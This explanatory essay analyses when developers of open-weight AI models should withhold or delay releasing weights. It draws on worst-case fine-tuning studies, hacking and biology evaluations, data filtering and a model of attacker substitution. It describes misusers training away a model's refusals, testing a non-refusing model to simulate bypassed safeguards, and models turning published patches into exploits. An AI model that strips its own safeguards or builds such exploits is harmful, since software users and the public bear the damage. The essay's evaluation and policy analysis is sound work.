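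Inkling was also an easy case for the method, because the company found little added risk and so didn't have to decide whether society was ready for a more dangerous model. When a model does well on ordinary tasks but adds serious risk, the company will have to choose between stopping at a hosted service and going further.

### The steps between closed and public

Özcan and colleagues also proposed a tiered scheme, in which openness grows in proportion to demonstrated safety. They expect most models to remain suitable for full release. If a frontier model passes a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, they want developers to prepare a playbook of more limited forms of access.

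In one of these, the developer lets only credentialed researchers download the weights. The model for this is medical research, where the genetics archive dbGaP and the UK Biobank give sensitive data to approved users who must follow security rules. In another, researchers experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they can work with the model without getting its weights. Combined with the stages that Thinking Machines describes, the options look like this:

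| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Customers | Filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who want to change the model | Inspect their training data and withdraw the result |
| Sandbox | Approved researchers | Set the limits of each experiment and end access |
| Verified download | Credentialed researchers | Choose the recipients and set security rules |
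| Public weights | Anyone | Publish a corrected version and ask people to switch |

A verified download takes the weights off the developer's machines. If one careless laboratory lets a stranger copy the file, the developer has in effect published the model. A leak of medical records is also serious, but a leaked model is a working tool that anyone can retrain. The sandbox is the better choice for a model whose danger comes from what a few people could do with it, though it may be too restrictive for researchers who need to take the model apart.

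The early stages produce useful but limited evidence. A few months of service logs will show what people ask for, including some attempts at misuse, but not what those people would achieve without filters. Hosted fine-tuning gives a better idea, since customers change the model's behaviour, but anyone with dangerous plans has good reason to avoid a service that inspects training data and wait for the weights instead.

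All of these arrangements cost money to build and run, and Özcan and colleagues say developers committed to openness should be ready to pay for them. They also suggest that developers help people use existing open models instead of releasing more powerful ones simply for the sake of openness. For example, a school or clinic that can't get an existing model working gains little from a stronger one.

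Özcan and colleagues would leave it to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to develop thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. They also want specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure involved throughout, and cite two reports on AI and biological weapons to show why. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while the RAND Corporation looked mainly at general language models. Both found that current systems still required substantial expertise, but RAND described the danger with much more urgency. A company with a single "biology" category could set very different thresholds depending on which report it followed.

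Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too capable for any safe form of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They accept that withholding such models may be the safest course, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts agree on it. They also expect the playbook's tiers to change, for instance if better ways of tracing models make it safe to release more capable ones.

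### When a withheld model becomes releasable

Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model held back today may become less risky as the world around it changes, and that new evidence might then justify opening it. Because withholding can be temporary, a company that believes in openness can more easily accept a limit on release.

A short postponement may only give the developer time to test. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, citing safety, delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, then released it that August. The delay was far too short for society's defences to change much.

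A longer delay can give people time to build defences. Suppose a developer withholds a model because it can find flaws in widely used software. If trusted defenders use it for a year to find and fix those flaws, a criminal who downloads it later will find fewer of them, though the model could still find flaws in newer software. The wait could be much longer for biology, where defences are slower to build.

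Under a policy like DeepSeek's, a withheld model can also become releasable because a rival publishes a more dangerous one, even if defences haven't improved. A developer that publishes a model it once withheld should therefore explain whether the reason is better defences or a rival's release.

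## Can developers tell before release that a model has crossed the limit?

A policy like DeepSeek's or Meta's takes effect only once someone has measured what the model can do. The developer has to measure this before it publishes the weights, when few outsiders have used the model. If a correction arrives a month later, the developer can't withhold the model, because people already have their own copies.

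Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may still have that ability if the testers phrased the request badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too early.

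Anthropic ran into this problem the same month. After extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out that a model had crossed the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Anthropic can add safeguards to Opus 4.6 if worse evidence emerges, but a developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights.

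### What a misuser could make of the model

Testing a model exactly as the developer plans to publish it reveals little about what a determined misuser could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that recent open-weight developers had estimated harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, examined gpt-oss before its release in August 2025.

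A model's test score can be misleading if the model refuses to answer. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20 percent. OpenAI then trained an internal version further, and it beat the experts, partly because it was more capable and partly because it no longer refused.

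A worst-case test also needs an assumption about who would misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled group with good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. The last condition matters because a group that could build its own model wouldn't need OpenAI's.

Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the misuser vague, and proposes that they specify the misuser's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing starts. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result can decide afterwards that only an implausibly skilled attacker could have achieved it. Medical researchers similarly register their plan for a trial before they see the data.

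### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

DeepSeek now tests without service-level safeguards, and Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study on Inkling. OpenAI's earlier study covered biology and hacking, two of the three areas that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The researchers left out the third, AI systems improving themselves, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

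They trained separate versions of the larger gpt-oss model to do as well as possible in each area. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and also compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to simulate a user who had got around its safeguards.

| Test | Further-trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
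|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how that people rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Fixing problems in procedures that are not online | Worse | Better than all three |
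| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, without hints | Neither solved any | Not compared |

For the fourth test, PhD scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, so that a model could not find the answers on the web. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the outside tests with OpenAI.

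Extra training helped a good deal in biology but hardly at all in hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI checked both an absolute limit and the marginal risk, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For the absolute limit, it asked whether a misuser could train the model up to the "High" threshold in either area. Its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High", even with OpenAI's own training methods. For the marginal risk, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored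 at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release, along with threat scenarios and available safeguards.

The study has two strengths. Few misusers could train a model better than OpenAI can. The researchers also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, which probably makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was.

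But they admit that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped team might have got more out of the model. They also considered only test scores, although a model that is cheap to run or easy to retrain could do more harm than another with the same score.

The first conclusion also depends on OpenAI's rating of o3 as below "High". gpt-oss did about as well as o3 or worse, so OpenAI could treat it as below the threshold too. Greenblatt gave perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3 had crossed the companies' biological thresholds. If he was right, scoring slightly below o3 is much less reassuring. The study is good evidence of how gpt-oss compared with other models in 2025, but weaker evidence that it was safe in absolute terms.

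### When later training changes the answer

A worst-case study also goes out of date quickly, because people keep improving a model after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and two months later announced GLM-5.3, which was much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the improvement came solely from fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In principle, anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's skills could have done the same.

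Most people don't have those skills, so small groups may not be able to repeat Z.ai's work. But Z.ai's results do mean that OpenAI's disappointing attempt to improve gpt-oss's hacking is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do for a stronger model. A developer that wants to allow for later training has to leave some room between its test results and its limit.

Z.ai noticed the change before publishing the new weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of GLM-5.3's abilities on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. After the release, on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities, and Fasano and colleagues published theirs twelve days later. A developer's own tests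 can therefore detect a dangerous ability before release, but whether the developer then withholds the model depends on its having a limit.

### What SaferAI found in GLM-5.2

The non-profit SaferAI had evaluated the earlier GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, on hacking and biology tasks, SaferAI found the model trailing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by just a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

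Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". He is right about hosted models, but refusals prevent much less misuse when the weights are published. If GLM-5.2 had refused every task, a skilled misuser would have had to remove the refusals first. Its complete lack of refusals mostly helps people without the skill to do that.

The trouble with Opus 4.7 shows that outsiders can often measure an open model more fully than a closed one. When a closed model refuses a request, testers don't know what it would otherwise have done unless its developer lends them a version without safeguards. Applying a release limit that compares a new model with the closed frontier, as DeepSeek's does, requires this information. Without it, testers may underestimate the closed model and overestimate how much a new open one adds.

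CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is somewhat less stark. It called the model's safeguards and security mixed, and found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. SaferAI and CAISI used different questions, so "refused none" describes only SaferAI's test. CAISI agreed about the model's abilities, judging it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

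Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. SaferAI could report what the model did but had no commitment from Z.ai to compare the results with. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI came out months later.

### From a test score to a real attack

Zhang describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Each provides evidence about a different part of an attack.

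A benchmark shows whether a model can answer a question or complete a task, and testers can easily repeat it on every version. But in the gpt-oss study, most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, so a high score showed that the model had knowledge useful to an attacker, but not that a beginner could carry out its advice by hand and notice when something had gone wrong.

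A trial with novices can test whether a model helps untrained people do lab work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence. It did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

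This is the most direct evidence available on novices. It weakens any argument based only on benchmark scores that amateurs could use models to make pathogens, because these models scored well in biology but didn't make beginners competent in virology.

The trial doesn't show that the model gave no help, because few people in either group finished, and a trial of this size can't detect a moderate change in a rare outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 76 people succeed without a model and 8 of 77 succeed with one. The success rate has roughly doubled, but a gap of four people could easily be luck. A small cell of attackers might also have more time, more prior training and a stronger motive than volunteers.

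Trials are also slow, because researchers have to recruit people, teach them to work safely and wait for the experiments to finish. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial, and GLM-5.2 followed four months later. A developer can run a benchmark in the two weeks that Z.ai allowed itself, but not a trial like this one. The developer has to reason from an older trial to a newer model, and that reasoning gets weaker the more the model has improved.

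Tests of hacking ability can be more realistic, because testers can build an imitation network and let a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, such as finding a single flaw, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks from start to finish. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often surveyed the target and got through an early stage of the break-in, but it couldn't complete the remaining steps and solved none of the multi-stage scenarios.

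That limitation didn't last long in open models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

A success rate of one in ten matters more against some targets than others. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws can let a model fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but someone breaking into a hospital's live network may set off an alarm on the first failure. Wallace and colleagues made the same point when they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional hacking contests. So a release limit for hacking would be too lenient for attacks on downloaded software if it counted only first-try successes, and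 too strict for attacks on live networks if it allowed unlimited tries.

A simulated network also lacks staff who might notice an intruder, and NIST's conclusion about Kimi K3 was about small, weakly defended networks. An actual attack would be stronger evidence, but with a new open-weight model, one could happen only after release.

Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent simulation for a biological attack. Testers can measure whether a novice completes a harmless version of one step, but they have to estimate the rest. A biological release limit will therefore depend more on judgement than a hacking limit does.

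### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to build a strong model that stays below the limit by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. If this works, the developer can publish the model, and users such as hospitals and translators get nearly everything they wanted.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The models trained without this text resisted later attempts to teach it to them much better than models protected by safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. The experiment is fairly clean because the models were otherwise similar, but they were far smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

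OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the general training data for harmful content and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the cuts had mattered, but it didn't.

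One explanation is that a model can still learn a lot from half of a large body of biology. The textbook account of how a virus enters a cell, for example, appears in thousands of documents, and a model that reads half of them will still learn it. The comparison is also rough, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also drew the more hopeful lesson that a misuser may not gain much quickly by training the model on the missing biology.

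These studies suggest that a developer has to remove a topic thoroughly from the training data, and should compare the result with an unfiltered model before relying on it. That comparison is expensive, because a second large model could cost as much to train as the first. The developer also has to choose its filter before training begins, months before it can test the finished model. If the filter has little effect, the developer still has to decide whether to withhold the model.

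Filtering also leaves hazardous information on the internet. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser better. A filtered model that can search well may recover published facts that its developer filtered out. Filtering should work better against know-how that scientists rarely write down, but that material is also the hardest to find and remove.

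Filtering training data is less well suited to hacking, because a model doesn't need specialized facts to hack. It finds a security flaw by reading a program, working out what it does and spotting a case the programmer forgot, which a good programming assistant also does when it fixes a bug. A developer could remove attack manuals from the training data, but removing programming would ruin the model for its most common professional use.

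The gpt-oss results support this. The model failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, so a developer that improves a model's ability to handle long tasks and use tools for office work will probably improve its hacking too. A developer can still choose not to train a model specifically to attack software, and Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that this would make a noticeable difference. But other people can add that training once the weights are public. Filtering probably won't keep a developer's models below a strict limit on hacking, so the developer will have to stop there or reconsider the limit.

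### The two mistakes a developer can make

Since tests can mislead, a developer has to decide whether it would rather risk publishing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a permanent mistake, whereas a developer that withholds a safe one can test it again and publish it in six months.

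Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, that publishing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and that delaying a harmless one by six months would deprive the public of 5 units of benefit. Publishing now would do 20 units of harm on average (2 percent of 1,000), while waiting would lose just under 5 units of benefit. The developer should therefore wait, even though the model is very probably safe. If the delay would lose 30 units of benefit, the developer should publish.

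The calculation assumes that six months of further work would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If the developer learned nothing and published anyway, the delay would not have reduced the risk unless defences had improved in the meantime. A pause is therefore most useful when the developer has a particular test to run or defenders have a particular set of flaws to fix.

If Krueger is right that no test can show a model is safe, a developer also can't easily correct a mistaken finding that a model is dangerous. It would have to accept a weaker standard, such as a worst-case study that finds nothing alarming, or hold the model back indefinitely. Advocates of openness have good reason to worry that a temporary hold will become permanent because nobody can say what result would end it. A developer can address this worry by publishing its standard for release when it announces the hold.

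Delaying a release also deprives people of the model's benefits. Besides cyber defenders and speakers of neglected languages, Tse and colleagues list people without reliable internet connections and researchers who need to see inside a model. Their losses are easy to overlook because there is no single event for anyone to report.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks wide access also prevents attacks, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

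If a developer wrongly judges a model dangerous and withholds its weights, offering it as a hosted service would reduce the harm but not remove it. Most programmers and office workers could still use the model, so the loss would fall mainly on the smaller group who need the weights, including defenders like Hugging Face's security staff.

The harm from wrongly judging a model safe would also be harder to repair in biology than in hacking because, as Amodei argued, defences in biology are slow. The case for waiting when results are unclear is therefore strongest in biology, where developers' tests are also the least direct.

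## Does one developer's restraint delay attackers?

Waiting for better evidence protects people only if attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere in the meantime. A developer who accepts a release limit in principle may therefore doubt it is worth keeping if a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months.

Doubt that one developer's restraint delays attackers also lets the baseline rise with every release. Whether that doubt is justified in a given case depends on how soon a substitute for the withheld model appears and who can use it.

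### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to top a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days.

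American companies had spent the spring restricting their strongest models, and Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. If a Chinese company could publish something comparable three months later, that restraint had delayed attackers by three months. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the debate about banning Chinese open models that Kimi K3's launch set off. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

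Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before it published the weights, and British and American government testers tested it during that time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far models got in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, which the strongest models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

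So K3 was close to the frontier in ordinary coding but well behind it in hacking, and its release did not cancel the head start that Anthropic had given defenders. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early technical verdict on K3 "meh", but argued that enforcing a ban would be futile and that people should prepare for stronger open models.

### How long the delay lasts

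Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

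Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking are fairly close. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research had estimated 5.7 months that spring. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

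These figures suggest how long a closed company can keep an ability out of public downloads. When an open-weight developer withholds a model, the delay depends on how far behind the next open-weight developer is, and that gap can be much shorter. Moonshot's K3 overtook Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six weeks after that model was published, and Z.ai published the weights of the stronger GLM-5.3 about a month later. Withholding K3 would have delayed hackers by roughly a month.

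The time needed to find a substitute depends on the attacker, so none of these gaps measures it. An intelligence service might steal a closed model the week it is finished, while a petty criminal may be unable to run even an open one.

### Whom the delay holds back

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model around this difference, with three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a competitor's release. Opportunistic attackers act mainly when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software, and they often lack the sophisticated attackers' ways of getting a substitute model.

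Commey assumes that if the developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a model is worth *q* to a group that finds substitutes at rate *λ*, releasing it adds an expected *q* × e^(−*λt*) to what the group has at time *t*, where e^(−*λt*) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute.

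After one year of withholding, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of defenders. If both groups find the model equally useful, release therefore benefits defenders more than it benefits sophisticated attackers. Sophisticated attackers would gain more if defenders found substitutes faster than they did, and could gain more if the model were far more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they would gain nearly the model's full value from release.

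Commey adds a one-time expected loss for irreversibility, because nobody can recall copies of published weights, and counts ordinary misuse separately. The baseline irreversibility loss is 0.38 for weights published with safeguards, 0.52 for weights published with minimal restrictions, and zero for a model that stays closed.

The table breaks down Commey's baseline case. The units are arbitrary, and a total closer to zero is better.

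| | Withhold permanently | Selected defenders first, public after 1.72 years | Publish with safeguards | Publish with minimal restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of access | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from sophisticated attackers, after defence | −1.62 | −1.04 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
| Irreversibility | 0 | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
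| Cost of delay | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.96 |

Each year, publishing with safeguards brings 0.340 of benefit, 0.361 of harm from sophisticated attackers and 0.236 of harm from opportunistic misuse. Commey discounts the future at 35 percent a year, so a permanent yearly amount is worth the yearly amount divided by 0.35 today. The total is (0.340 − 0.361 − 0.236) ÷ 0.35 − 0.38, or about −1.11.

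Permanent withholding prevents nearly all opportunistic misuse, but it does badly because sophisticated attackers may find a substitute before defenders do. While only the attackers have one, they do 1.24 units of harm a year, compared with 0.36 once the developer has published the model with safeguards and everyone has it.

The plan that starts with selected defenders wins narrowly, and irreversibility is the reason. Without that cost, publishing immediately with safeguards would score −0.73 and the 1.72-year delay −0.86. Someone who fears a permanently available model that helps with pandemics would set the cost far above 0.38. At about twice that figure, even permanent withholding would beat immediate publication. (Commey capped the delay at two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation.)

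With everything else at the baseline, permanent withholding beats immediate publication with safeguards only if sophisticated attackers need about three years on average to find a substitute. Given the evidence on open-weight lags, three years looks optimistic for hacking, but a delay that long may be possible for an ability that fewer companies are pursuing.

Commey chose these values for illustration, so they can't settle whether a real developer should publish. In a test of 2,048 other combinations, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, giving selected defenders access first in 31 percent, permanent withholding in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on the chosen combinations, and widening the ranges raised permanent withholding to 32 percent.

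The model also overstates the benefit of a lone developer's restraint. It assumes opportunistic misuse stays low for as long as that developer withholds, but if the substitute is a rival's open-weight model, opportunists can download it too. Much of the advantage of withholding in that row of the table would then disappear.

Commey concludes that a capability threshold is a sensible trigger for caution but isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because two equally capable models can warrant different decisions. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3, so far fewer opportunists could use it after publication than could have used an equally capable model that runs on ordinary computers. The decision could also differ if sophisticated attackers already had a substitute for only one of the models, or if defenders could put one to use much faster than the other.

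### What a few months can buy

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both the stronger models and its own better methods for steering them.

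Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders protect themselves before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In the baseline case, where defenders take about five months on average, a six-month head start succeeds about 60 percent of the time and a two-week one about 9 percent. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 gave its security partners enough time for tests, but by these estimates it was too short for most organisations to protect themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the permanent rule at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations must register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

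Even a long delay may achieve little if defenders are slow. If defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would also succeed about 11 percent of the time.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic tested this with 18 recent Firefox patches, and Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of them without help. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes Anthropic's team as saying that one person can now do this for a month's worth of patches in an afternoon. Open models can do this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla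 had published but not yet shipped to users.

The head start therefore helps most where one organisation controls the software and can update every copy quickly. *A year to fix security*, a developer's blog post on jyn.dev, argues that frontier models can find and fix flaws in the time left but that deploying the fixes is the hard part. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that would send flaws found by AI to people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs those flaws. A head start of a few months would help much less against a pandemic.

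The time before open models catch up with closed ones can also be used to warn of new dangers. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese officials may expect American companies to meet these dangers first, leaving Beijing time to block a release. Scott Alexander similarly expects the closed companies to have about six months to warn everyone else. The warning is useful only if someone is prepared to prevent the release of the next open model.

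### When several developers withhold together

Commey treats an attacker's routes to a substitute as separate chances that add up. In an invented split of the attackers' rate of 0.95, three rival open-weight developers each contribute 0.22, and theft, distillation and other routes contribute the remaining 0.29.

| Rivals that also withhold | Attackers' rate per year | Average wait for a substitute |
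|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 12.6 months |
| One | 0.73 | 16.4 months |
| Two | 0.51 | 23.5 months |
| All three | 0.29 | 41.4 months |

The first rival to join adds about four months to the delay, and the last adds about eighteen. A developer deciding alone sees only the first four months and may reasonably think withholding is pointless. One hold-out also removes most of the delay the others have achieved. Joint withholding keeps the model from opportunists too, since they depend on public releases, but only as long as every developer keeps withholding.

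But defenders rely on those releases too. If the three rivals' models also accounted for 0.66 of the defenders' rate of 0.70, joint withholding would leave defenders almost no way to get a substitute. Permanent withholding would then score −1.98, slightly worse than publishing with minimal restrictions. Giving selected defenders the model for two years and then publishing it with safeguards would score −0.91, better than anything in the baseline table. In this example, joint withholding is worth doing only if defenders get access.

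Restraint also delays attackers only while other routes to a similar model stay slow. The White House claims that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, though Semafor notes that some experts are sceptical. A company that can copy a hosted model this way doesn't need anyone to publish weights. Companies that withhold weights but sell access would also have to make distillation harder.

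Few developers are near the open frontier in hacking, and three of them, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are Chinese. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop their releases, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. Beijing could therefore limit all three developers without waiting for them to agree, but that limit would not bind an American or European developer that published an equally capable model.

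## Have stated limits held when they became costly?

Joint withholding protects people only while every developer keeps to it. Before a developer gives up users for a shared limit, it will want to know whether the others have ever kept a limit of their own when doing so hurt them.

There appears to be no clear case of a developer committed to open weights publicly withholding or delaying a model because it had reached a limit the developer had already stated. Several companies have withheld weights over safety concerns without having a limit, and OpenAI delayed an open model while checking it against one.

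The limits may be too recent to have been tested. Meta stated its limit in February 2025 and DeepSeek on 3 December 2026, and many of the open models published in between were probably well below both limits. A company might also shelve a dangerous model, or train the dangerous ability out of it, without telling anyone. So the record doesn't show that limits fail under pressure, but a rival deciding whether to trust one has to rely on the company's word and its behavior in easier cases.

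### Weights withheld without a limit

OpenAI set the first well-known example in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no language model on sale then, so it wasn't protecting revenue, although critics accused it of seeking publicity. It had warned in its charter a year earlier that safety concerns would reduce what it published, but it hadn't named an ability that would lead it to withhold a model.

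Meta has done the same on a smaller scale. In June 2023 it described Voicebox, a model that imitates voices, and kept it private because of the risk of misuse. A month later it published Llama 2 in three sizes and held back a fourth, with 34 billion weights, because it lacked time to test it thoroughly. It published the larger 70-billion version the same day, so it can't have thought the withheld model was too capable to release. Neither decision required Meta to give up much, since people who wanted a Llama 2 model could choose a smaller or larger one.

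Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best example of a company that normally publishes its weights slowing down because of a danger. Z.ai waited even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just overtaken its previous model, which gave it a strong commercial reason to hurry. But Z.ai hadn't stated a limit beforehand, and it published the weights once it had prepared for the model's hacking ability.

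### OpenAI's two delays in 2025

OpenAI, a closed developer that occasionally publishes weights, delayed gpt-oss twice, and only the second delay was for safety. On 10 June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model would not arrive that month because researchers had found something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI published the model on 5 August.

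There is good reason to think the second delay was about safety. OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework that April, so the "High" thresholds for biology and hacking were public before the model was ready. The company also ran and published its worst-case study, which took a lot of work that it probably wouldn't have done just for appearances.

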